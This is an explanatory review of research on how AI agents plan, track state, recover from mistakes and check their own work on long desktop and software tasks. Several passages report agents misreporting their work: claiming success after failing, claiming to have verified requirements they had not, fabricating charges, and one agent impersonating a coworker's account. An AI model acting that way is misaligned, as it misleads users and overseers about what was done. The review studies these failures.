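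An agent can't always work out all of a task's steps, and how they depend on each other, before it starts. For example, the template chosen in the header of an expense claim determines which expense types the form offers, and an agent new to the system may learn this only when it opens the form.

### Where the plan comes from

In ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, a language model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and observes the result. In the expense claim, the thought might be that an earlier claim should contain the employee number. The action would be to open that claim, and the observation would be the page that appears. Such an agent adapts easily because it commits to only one step at a time, but it may never write down that the attachments still have to be done. ReAct is still in use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,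 a web page from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists it among the harnesses its staff choose from.

Other agents write a full plan before acting, so a person or a second model can check it for missing subtasks before the agent starts. But the plan relies on guesses about screens the agent hasn't seen, such as the form with the template.

A manager can also hand subtasks to workers, as in the 2024 system *Agent S*. The worker that looks up the employee number doesn't need forty receipts in its context, and it could run at the same time as the worker that collects them. But the manager has to give each worker every rule relevant to its subtask, and the extra model calls take time. Agent S3, a later version, dropped the manager and let a single model revise its plan at any step.

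Another approach is to run the whole task several times and let a judge, usually another model, pick the best result. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each *OSWorld* task. A single run succeeded about 58% of the time, and at least one of the ten runs succeeded on about 78% of the tasks. A perfect judge could therefore raise the success rate by about 20 percentage points, though a real judge would raise it by less. Each attempt also needs a fresh copy of the computer, and on a real expense system ten attempts could submit ten claims.

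Models now do much of this work themselves. Developers train them to reason at length before they act, so one model can draft a plan, find a gap in it and revise it without a harness prompting it to. The seven models in *OSWorld 2.0* worked without a separate planner or manager.

### Testing the plan without the execution

A failed task rarely shows whether the plan was bad or the agent carried it out badly. Benchmarks mostly don't help distinguish the two, since Chen and colleagues found that the explicit evaluation in 64 benchmarks for computer and robot agents focused on acting. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests plans on their own. It has 4,209 cases in 22 domains, including some cases adapted from recordings of computer use. The models only write plans or choose tools, and nothing they propose is executed.

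In 1,109 cases, the model writes a complete plan before acting. In another 900, it receives a half-finished task with the results so far and chooses the next one to three actions. In the remaining 2,200, it faces irrelevant tools, a broken tool, or an impossible task. An AI judge compares each answer with a reference solution, but accepts a different solution if it would work. This matters for a task like the expense claim, which can be completed in 74 valid orders.

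The judge also labels errors, and one answer can contain several. The examples below illustrate the six error types using the expense claim, and the percentages are GPT-5's error rates.

| Error type | Example in the expense claim | Whole plans | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | Summarising the trip's costs instead of claiming them | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Stopping early or leaving out a subtask | Filling in the form but never submitting it | 2.9% | 0.8% |
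| Broken constraint | Using an account code that the rules reserve for another expense | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| Faulty logic | Filling in the header before finding the employee number | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| Wrong use of a tool | Searching the bank's website for an emailed ticket | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| Hallucination | Making up an employee number | 3.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 almost always understood the goal. Most of its mistakes in writing whole plans broke a stated rule, while its most common mistake in choosing the next actions was faulty logic. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern.

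To compare the two kinds of planning fairly, Sun and colleagues gave 12 models the same 300 cases in both forms.

| Model | Correct whole plans | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.3% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 73.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 42.3% | 76.1% |

A whole plan contains more decisions than a single next action, so the averages don't show that agents should plan one step at a time. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87% for one action to 78% for two and 67% for three, close to what independent errors would produce. At that rate, it would get ten actions right about 26% of the time. Yet the judge marked its whole plans correct in 80% of cases, even though most plans in the benchmark have between 6 and 15 steps. The judge must have applied a different standard to whole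 plans than to next actions.

The comparison between models is more informative, because the judge scored them all the same way. GPT-4o, from 2024, could usually choose a sensible next action but could rarely write a whole plan. GPT-5 did both well, and its accuracy stayed at about 75% regardless of plan length, while GPT-4o's fell from 36% on plans of up to five steps to 4% on plans of more than twenty.

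GPT-5 was easier to distract. On a subset of cases, adding two to ten irrelevant tools lowered its share of correct whole plans from 77% to 55%, but its share of correct next actions fell only from 85% to 79%. This fits the earlier result that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in *OSWorld* when it was given all 158 application tools at once.

Replanning varied a lot between models. When a tool returned an error and a substitute was available, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to it in 76% to 78% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 44%, and in 24% it called the broken tool again. Models were also poor at detecting missing information. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements, but when information was missing it refused only 40%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 19%. In the expense claim, an agent with this weakness might invent the employee number.

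### From better plans to better results

Sun and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a model's failures come from planning or execution. If the model writes poor plans, the fault is in planning, and if it fails despite good plans, the fault is probably in execution. They tried this on 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a test in which an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated user. Each model attempted the tasks without a written plan, then with its own plan, and then with that plan revised after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro.

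| Model | Reward, no plan | Reward, own plan | Reward, revised plan | Correct plans before revision | Correct plans after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0% | 83.5% |

Revision roughly doubled the share of correct plans but raised the reward by only 0.03 to 0.07. If we treat the reward as a success rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 62% of tasks before revision, when 43% of its plans were correct, so it must have repaired or ignored many faulty plans. After revision, 83.5% of its plans were correct and it succeeded on 69% of tasks, so at least 14% of tasks failed even though the judge had accepted the plan.

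The scores for the revised plans are probably too high, because the critic used the same criteria as the benchmark. The critic was also a stronger model than the three it advised, so some of the gain in reward came from the critic's ability rather than theirs.

When the smaller open models criticised and revised their own answers, their whole plans mostly improved, but their choices of next action often got worse. Qwen3-VL-32B's score on next actions fell from 74% to 63% when it reviewed its own answers without the list of error types.

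### What more reasoning buys

In *OSWorld 2.0*, the models that wrote more before finishing also tended to complete more tasks. The table gives each model's output tokens, which include reasoning and commands, at its highest reasoning setting. Sonnet took one action per step, while the other three models could take several.

| Model | Output tokens per task | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
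| GPT-5.5 | 37,100 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 150,000 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 224,000 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185,900 | 8.3% | 41.5% |

GPT-5.5 used about 2,900 tokens for each percentage point of completion. Opus 4.7 used roughly 22,000 more tokens for each point it gained over GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 used 31,000 more for each point it gained over Opus 4.7. Reasoning seems to give sharply diminishing returns, but the comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in much more than how long they reason, including their training and the resolution at which they see screenshots. They also come from two companies that divide text into tokens differently, so a token is not quite the same unit for both.

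Token counts can be misleading, because an agent may write a lot when it is planning carefully or when it is stuck. Sonnet 4.6 used five times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and completed fewer tasks. The differences between the top models are also small. The two Opus models are two or three tasks apart out of 108, and a completion rate of 20.6% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

A better test changes only the reasoning setting of one model. *OSWorld 2.0* also did this, with settings from low to maximum. At the token counts where GPT-5.5 had already reached its best results, the Claude models were still near the bottom of their range, so the extra reasoning apparently helped them. Raising the step limit from 150 to 300 or 500 left GPT-5.5's completion rate about the same.

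These results date from June 2026. In OpenAI's newer figures, GPT-6 Astra scores higher and takes less time per task than its predecessor, so an agent's planning can improve without taking longer.

### Long tasks in text

Software tasks can be used to study reasoning because they involve little screen reading or clicking. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compares their success with the time skilled people need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the agent is expected to succeed in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the agent itself works.

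To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the fraction is one half. If $\beta$ were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 92% of one-hour tasks.

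In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It attributed the growth in horizons since 2019 mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. Later that year, GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

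The twelve-hour figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tasks were too easy to measure such a model well. METR's (2026) suite of 228 tasks included 31 of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

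ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

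METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

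Agents do far worse on long desktop tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, so their 50% horizons on that benchmark would be under 45 minutes. METR's page lists no horizon for either model, but the twelve-hour horizon it lists for Opus 4.6 is at least 16 times as long.

Some of this gap comes from differences between the tests. A desktop task counts as complete only if every check passes, and its requirements may be scattered across emails and old files, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. Some desktop tasks, such as closing a moving pop-up, are also easy for people but hard for agents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to computer use and other fields, and reports similar exponential trends there at different absolute levels. The software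 results make it unlikely that task length alone explains these models' failures, because the models can sustain long work when the goal is written down and they can act through text.

### Not knowing the software

Some bad plans come from not knowing the program. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, agents had to edit a video in a project with a timeline, which records where each clip starts and how it changes into the next. They worked out the edit from still frames and applied simple commands with ffmpeg, a program for converting video. The results resembled the target but lost the timeline and the timing of the transitions. A person who edits video would have known that the project itself mattered and planned the work differently.

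In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents were mainly working out what a tool does in 13.8% of the five-step stretches examined, compared with 10.1% for carrying out actions.

Not knowing the menus is a smaller problem, since step-by-step directions from Zhou and colleagues barely raised GPT-5.4's pass rate. These directions explain how to reach a command, but not what a finished video project or engineering drawing has to contain. Tutorials don't reliably supply that knowledge either. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed only two of the 22 *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that require following a tutorial.

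### Why success does not always repeat

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In the ten-run experiment with Agent S3 and GPT-5, the agent completed about 36% of the *OSWorld* tasks in every run, 42% in some runs, and the remaining 22% in none. METR describes a similar split for GPT-5 on software tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, where it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

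Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measure reliability as the chance that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed. If a task has $c$ successes in $n$ runs, its score is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With two successes in three runs, one of the three possible pairs contains only successes, so the score for $k = 2$ is 1/3. Averaging over tasks gives a measure called Pass^k.

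Randomness was the first of three explanations tested for inconsistent results between runs. A language model normally draws each token from a probability distribution, so two runs can differ from the first word. Removing this randomness made two small open models more reliable, but it lowered the share of tasks that a third, Qwen3-VL-8B, solved in all three runs from 22% to 17%. None of the three models became fully consistent, because the computer itself can vary, for example in timing. Purely cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the same measure from 61% to 56%.

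Ambiguous instructions mattered more. In the June task, for instance, the user doesn't say which file format to keep when the dialog appears. An agent could reasonably choose either, so a script that accepts only one would pass some runs and fail others. The researchers rewrote the *OSWorld* instructions to state what the scripts checked, without giving away the solution.

Their third explanation was that the agent chooses a different plan each time. They used what had worked and failed in earlier runs to make a plan for the next runs, then refined that plan once more.

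| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Clarified, with a refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 42.4% |

The figures are the shares of tasks solved in all three runs. Clearer instructions helped every model, while learned plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers suspect this is because Claude prefers to use code, which changes files in ways that the model reviewing its runs could not see. Having a fixed plan is not enough by itself to make a model more reliable. When the small open models followed a plan written from the first screenshot alone, two were about as reliable as in their ordinary runs and the third improved only slightly. The plans that helped GPT-5, by contrast, drew on experience of the task.

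Both gains are probably larger than a user would see. The clarified instructions used information from the scoring scripts, and the learned plans relied on knowing for certain which earlier runs had succeeded. In everyday use, an agent could get some of the same benefit by asking the user. Kimi's three-run reliability rose from 36% to 63% when it had up to five retries and a simulated user explained what was wrong after a failure. It rose to 50% when Kimi retried after being told only that it had failed.

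## Keeping track of a long task and checking the result

In the expense claim, 483 steps came between reading the reimbursement rules and submitting the form. Throughout, the agent had to remember the rules, the amounts and which documents it still had to attach, and notice any wrong entries.

### How errors add up, and how repairs offset them

If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $N$ steps are right is $p^N$. At 99% per step, an agent gets through the 30 steps of a typical *OSWorld* task without a mistake 74% of the time. It gets through 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on *OSWorld 2.0*, about 4% of the time.

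This treats every mistake as final, but an agent that types 4,813.50 into the June cell may see the error in the next screenshot and correct it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, allow for this with three conditions. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that the agent could still fix) or failed. Let $c_t$ be the chance that the run is clean after $t$ steps, and $x_t$ the chance that it is contaminated. A run starts clean, so $c_0 = 1$ and $x_0 = 0$, and each step changes the two chances as follows:

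$$c_{t+1} = (1-q)\,c_t + r\,x_t$$

$$x_{t+1} = q\,c_t + (1-r-b)\,x_t$$

Here $q$ is the chance of making an error, $r$ the chance of repairing one, and $b$ the chance that an error becomes permanent. The agent repairs an error before it becomes permanent with probability $r/(r+b)$, so when errors are rare, the chance $c_N$ that the run is clean after $N$ steps is roughly

$$\left(1 - \frac{q\,b}{r+b}\right)^N.$$

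The table gives the exact values for $q = 0.01$ and $b = 0.05$.

| Chance of repair per step | Clean after 30 steps | Clean after 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 4% |
| 5% | 82% | 21% |
| 25% | 93% | 58% |

An agent that never repaired its errors would need to get each step right 99.83% of the time to match the 58%. On a long task, better repair can therefore help as much as a large gain in accuracy per step.

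Real steps are not independent either. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents work through chains of dependent requests to online services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them separately. If success on each segment were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. An agent that copes with the early parts of a chain usually copes with the later ones, so failures cluster in a few runs. The grading also raised the pass rate, because it checked only the last segment and the earlier results that later ones depended on.

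Other evidence suggests that mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an older GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of the difference arises because hard edits are more likely to fail in the first place. Mistakes also get harder to repair as the work gets longer. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), the share of failed goals that agents corrected within seven further checks fell from 87.9% to 73.0% when the workload grew about sixteenfold.

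### Completion by task length

The models that *OSWorld 2.0* tested in mid-2026 did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Partial scores stayed much higher, so the agents were still doing a good part of the work.

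Short tasks could also be hard. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents (an average partial score above 0.7), while 44% were hard (an average below 0.3). The hard ones included tasks with moving pop-ups or edited images to check by eye.

To find out what stopped the agents, the benchmark's designers tagged each task with the challenges it contains and examined the runs of three models: GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M3. They labeled each challenge in a run "handled", "blocked" or "untested". "Handled" means the agent dealt with the challenge, including by a reasonable workaround. "Blocked" means it reached the challenge and failed because of it. "Untested" means it never reached the challenge, failed for another reason, or took a shortcut past it. Without the "untested" label, an agent that crashed on the first page of the expense system would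 count as having failed to respond to late emails.

All three models were weak on four challenges that involve information the instruction leaves out or that later changes.

| Challenge | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | The employee number appears only in an earlier claim |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Each of many purchase requests has its own approval |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | A manager's later message contradicts an earlier rule |
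| Dynamic environment | 10 | An email changes the claim while the agent is filling it in |

The labels support this conclusion better than the scores do. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both earned partial scores of about 45% to 46% on tasks with a dynamic environment, only slightly below their overall 49%, and Opus scored even lower on visual-spatial tasks. A task usually involves several challenges, so its score is weak evidence about any one of them.

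In the purchase-order task, a new chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading one team's request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents tended to treat these messages as background and stick to their earlier decisions. When information was missing, weaker agents often failed to ask for it. In a task about a visa-related form, the DS-2019, they submitted incomplete applications instead of asking the simulated user for the missing financial evidence.

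### What the expense claim required the agent to remember

The expense claim combines several of these difficulties. The evidence is spread over several applications, an email may arrive that changes the claim, and the agent should ask the user before submitting if the evidence is inconsistent.

Opus 4.7 found most of this information but lost exact details of the daily allowance and attachments before they reached the form. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes such losses to agents keeping the task state only in their reasoning or in a compressed version of it. A note such as "receipts checked" may be enough for the agent to continue working, but it doesn't record which receipt goes with which expense line.

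Before submitting, the agent could have caught the errors by opening the finished claim and comparing each line with the rules and documents. The successful submission showed only that the system had accepted the claim.

### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Agents spent little effort correcting themselves. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every model examined spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair combined. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. These agents failed most of their tasks, so the low figures probably don't mean that they made few mistakes.

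Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, directly tested whether models can repair their own mistakes. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on 184 desktop tasks, and human reviewers identified the decisive mistake in each. A program then replayed each run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake. From that point, the same model continued three times, each time with its own history and up to 100 more steps: without help, after a warning that an earlier step was wrong, and after being told what the error was and where it occurred.

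| Model | Noticed a problem without help | Recovered without help | Recovered after a warning | Recovered when told the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |

Telling the models where the mistake was helped far more than a warning, but even then they failed most of the time. Recovery also depended on the kind of mistake. Agents repaired some misclicks and typing errors immediately, without help. They mostly needed a warning to reread a value, and had to be told where the mistake was to repair a bad plan. Agents almost never recovered from mistakes about when to stop, doing so in only 2 of 86 runs even when told the location.

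Many errors aren't visible on the current screen. In one task, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles and made up the charges at step 14. The false figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into a draft post. Correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong. When a mistake was in an application used earlier, no agent recovered without returning to that application, and unaided agents returned in only 33% of runs.

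Mistakes seem even harder to repair once the agent loses the screenshot showing them, though the evidence is limited for the strongest models. The harness kept the last 20 screenshots. At 25 steps after the mistake, when the screenshot showing it was gone, none of the six models recovered in any run. For Opus 4.8, the published rates imply only seven runs at 25 steps. If its recovery rate had stayed at 18%, as it was at 20 steps, it would have had about a one in four chance of failing all seven. The result is more convincing across all six models together.

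These recovery rates understate how well agents repair ordinary mistakes, because Hu and colleagues started from runs that had failed. GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of the same tasks from a clean start, and the sample excludes any mistakes it repaired in those runs.

The same caution applies to the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, mostly from teams of agents answering research questions. Claude annotated the runs, following a written protocol. In 72% of the runs, information contradicting the error appeared before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The agents had often received the information they needed, so a longer memory alone would not have prevented the failures.

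### When an agent thinks it has finished

An agent can fail to recognise that its actions are having no effect. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

An agent can also do too much because it does not recognize that the task is complete. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tested agents as assistants for blind users, describes one that created a new Excel sheet as requested but then kept adding more. Another chose PDF as the export format in Word but never clicked the final Save button. Stopping too early, carrying on without effect and repeating an action accounted for 19.1% of the attempts that completed only part of a command.

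Coding agents often stop well before they run out of time. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where each "step" is a whole stage of a software project, only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. It did the same in 73% of the steps it passed. If half of all steps pass, such a report raises the chance that the work is correct from 50% to only 58%.

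Agents vary widely in how often they report success after failing a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the contents of the database. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%.

The newest models still report success falsely, even on work they do well. In the December 2026 office study by Artificial Analysis, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them (87%) the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations. Many of these attempts were nearly right, since the leading models scored 98%. The prompt told the models to finish once they believed the work was complete, so confident reports were to be expected, but they would have given a user no warning of the remaining errors.

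Most agents check their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents tried to verify their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases. But many wrong solutions passed the checks, and the agents repaired only 49% of those the checks caught.

An agent's checks can miss its mistakes partly because the agent chooses what to check. If it mistakes the subtotal of 3,918.50 for the June total, it may confirm that the cell contains 3,918.50 and that the file is saved. Both checks pass because they rely on the same misreading. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found the same problem among 45 command-line tasks that Kimi K3 failed. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it said it had verified all the requirements. In three cases it had seen a discrepancy but blamed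 something else, such as a fault in its own test.

A confirmation message can mislead an agent too. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to see whether agents would notice. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a forged success response. It declared the task finished without opening the order to check whether its status had changed. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, explains that Microsoft's test system, ThinkingBox, avoids this problem by grading the records an agent leaves behind.

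### Duplicate payments and missing bookings in newer models

Models released since September 2026 still lose track of what they have done. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including the leading models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 300 tasks across computers, phones and the web that took people an average of 68 steps each. All three leading models beat the human success rate on Linux, so poor clicking does not fully explain their remaining failures.

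State-tracking errors were among the four most common kinds, along with misread or misclicked controls, unsaved results, and problems with timing or dialogs. An agent might lose a value it had copied from another application or forget one of the files it had to produce. In a banking app, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel app, another made five confirmed bookings, the right number, but duplicated one and omitted another. To find the error, the agent had to compare each booking with the request rather than just count them.

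The harness may have contributed, because by default it showed agents only the current screen and the three most recent steps with their screenshots. Anything older was available only if it had been kept in some other form. Shen and colleagues do not report how many failures each kind of error caused.

Duplicate actions are especially risky when a response is slow or gets lost. If the screen goes blank after an agent submits a bank transfer, the agent cannot tell whether the bank received it, and trying again may pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite LIMBO, a 2026 benchmark in which leading models repeated a request that was still pending or had arrived twice in 56% to 74% of episodes. Giving every request a unique key, so that a server can recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. On an ordinary website, an agent can check the list of recent transfers before trying again.

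The best new models can keep much longer work on track. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays with changing responsibilities. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. The agents also had to follow the organisation's rules, so poor memory doesn't fully explain the low scores.

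### A manager, an executor and an auditor

One remedy is to store the task state outside the agent's working history and have something other than the agent that did the work decide what counts as done. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, built a harness on this principle. It maintains a record of requirements, files and facts, each with a status and the evidence for it. For the expense claim, part of the record might look like this:

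| Record | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employee number | Completed | Auditor found it in the earlier claim |
| Three documents attached | Pending | Auditor found only two |
| Flight amount matches the bank | Untrusted | A file changed during the audit |
| Missing registration receipt | Blocked | User has not answered |

The harness works in rounds:

1. The manager, a model with no access to the computer, compares the record with the original task. It chooses one open requirement and writes a contract for it, with a goal, tests for success and limits on what may change.
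2. An executor carries out the contract. It starts with the task, the record and the contract, but without the history of earlier rounds. The manager assigns it either the graphical interface or the command line. When it finishes, it writes a report, and the harness discards the rest of its history.
3. An auditor, which also starts fresh, inspects the computer with tools that only read. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning, and looks for evidence of its own. If the auditor changes anything relevant, the harness does not accept its report as proof of completion.
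4. The manager updates the record from the audit. It then starts another round, declares the task finished, reports that it is blocked, or asks the user.

In the experiments, a task could take up to 25 rounds. The executor had 30 minutes per round, and the manager and auditor had five minutes each. All three roles normally used the same model.

If the executor reported that all three documents were attached, the auditor would open the claim and count them. If the auditor found only two, the manager would leave the requirement pending and write a contract for the missing document.

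With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (8.3%), up from three (2.8%), and its partial score rose from 21.5% to 35.2%. For Claude Opus 4.7 on a subset of 34 tasks, the paper's summary gives an increase from 20.0% to 34.3%, but the paper's task-by-task results show an increase from 7 completed tasks (20.6%) to 12 (35.3%).

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the harness. The earlier runs used only the graphical interface, while in the new ones the agent could also use a shell. Qwen's earlier runs also had extended reasoning switched off. The Opus sample is small. Opus completed eight tasks that it hadn't completed before and didn't complete three that it had, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores rose on 17 of the 34 tasks, stayed the same on 7 and fell on 10.

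There is better evidence from WeaveBench, where agents must combine the screen and the command line. Ma and colleagues ran Qwen in Claude Code with and without the added roles. With them, the share of tasks passed rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

One WeaveBench example shows how a written record can break a loop. Without the harness, the agent recognised that a dialog in the network program Wireshark was not responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the record listed the failed dialog and the evidence still missing, and later executors collected that evidence another way. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

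The harness helped less when the difficult part was a single judgment or skill. On the data-science tasks in Terminal-Bench, success fell from 79.2% to 66.7%. An auditor cannot check a hidden scoring threshold, and if the manager has misunderstood the task, the auditor may confirm the wrong answer. Exact shapes, video timelines and fine mouse movements also remained difficult. The harness can record that a drawing is wrong, but the executor must still be able to draw it correctly.

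The harness's effect on token use also varied. With it, Qwen used 3.6 times as many output tokens on *OSWorld 2.0* and 2.3 times as many total tokens on WeaveBench, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. Opus used a third fewer tokens on 17 game tasks, probably because it completed more contracts at the first attempt.

### Summaries, notes and longer context

Most harnesses keep a single agent and manage what it remembers. A simple approach is to give it a longer context, the amount of text and images a model can take in at once. Current agents have contexts of about 200,000 to 1 million tokens, according to *REMORY* (2026). A 1920 by 1080 screenshot takes 2,691 tokens, so 318 screenshots take about 856,000, which would fit in the largest of these contexts with little room left, but not in the smallest. The model also has to find the right detail among hundreds of similar images, and Wang and colleagues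 note that models can overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

Compaction replaces older history with a summary. In *OneDayAgent* (2026), the harness does this automatically when the history takes up a set share of the context, and keeps the original task and the most recent actions in full. *ACM* (2026) lets the agent decide when to compress its history, by calling a tool when the history fills up with dead ends or details it no longer needs.

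Summaries can introduce errors. If "hotel receipt not checked" becomes "hotel receipt found" in the summary, the agent may skip the check. Some systems therefore let the agent look back at selected parts of the original history, according to the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026). The survey also reports that one such agent, HiconAgent, used about 30% less computation with a compressed history than with a full one.

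*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent with three kinds of memory. The agent sees recent screens with the actions taken on them, a summary of earlier progress and remaining work, and notes it has chosen to keep. The summary leaves out old positions of buttons and fields because they are useless once the screen changes. For the expense claim, the notes could hold the employee number and each receipt's amount, and the summary could list the lines that were still empty. The harness stores the complete history separately.

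*REMORY* adds a small neural network as a memory, which carries information from the earlier context alongside the written summary. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, did consistently better with it on benchmarks of long tasks. The drawback is that users can't read or correct this learned memory as they can a written note.

### Critics that check each step

A critic reviews each step while the task is in progress. On web tasks, Lee and colleagues separately tested their critic's two functions, keeping a running summary and checking clicks.

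| Help from the critic | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Qwen3-VL-32B, success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 13.5% |
| Click checks only | 35.1% | 21.4% |
| Running summary only | 42.9% | 23.4% |
| Both | 45.5% | 25.3% |

The summary helped both models more than the click checks did, and it accounted for most of Gemini's gain. These tasks allowed at most 15 steps, so even short tasks benefit from a record of progress. It is unclear whether the critic could keep an accurate summary over 300 steps, because each summary builds on the last and may repeat its mistakes.

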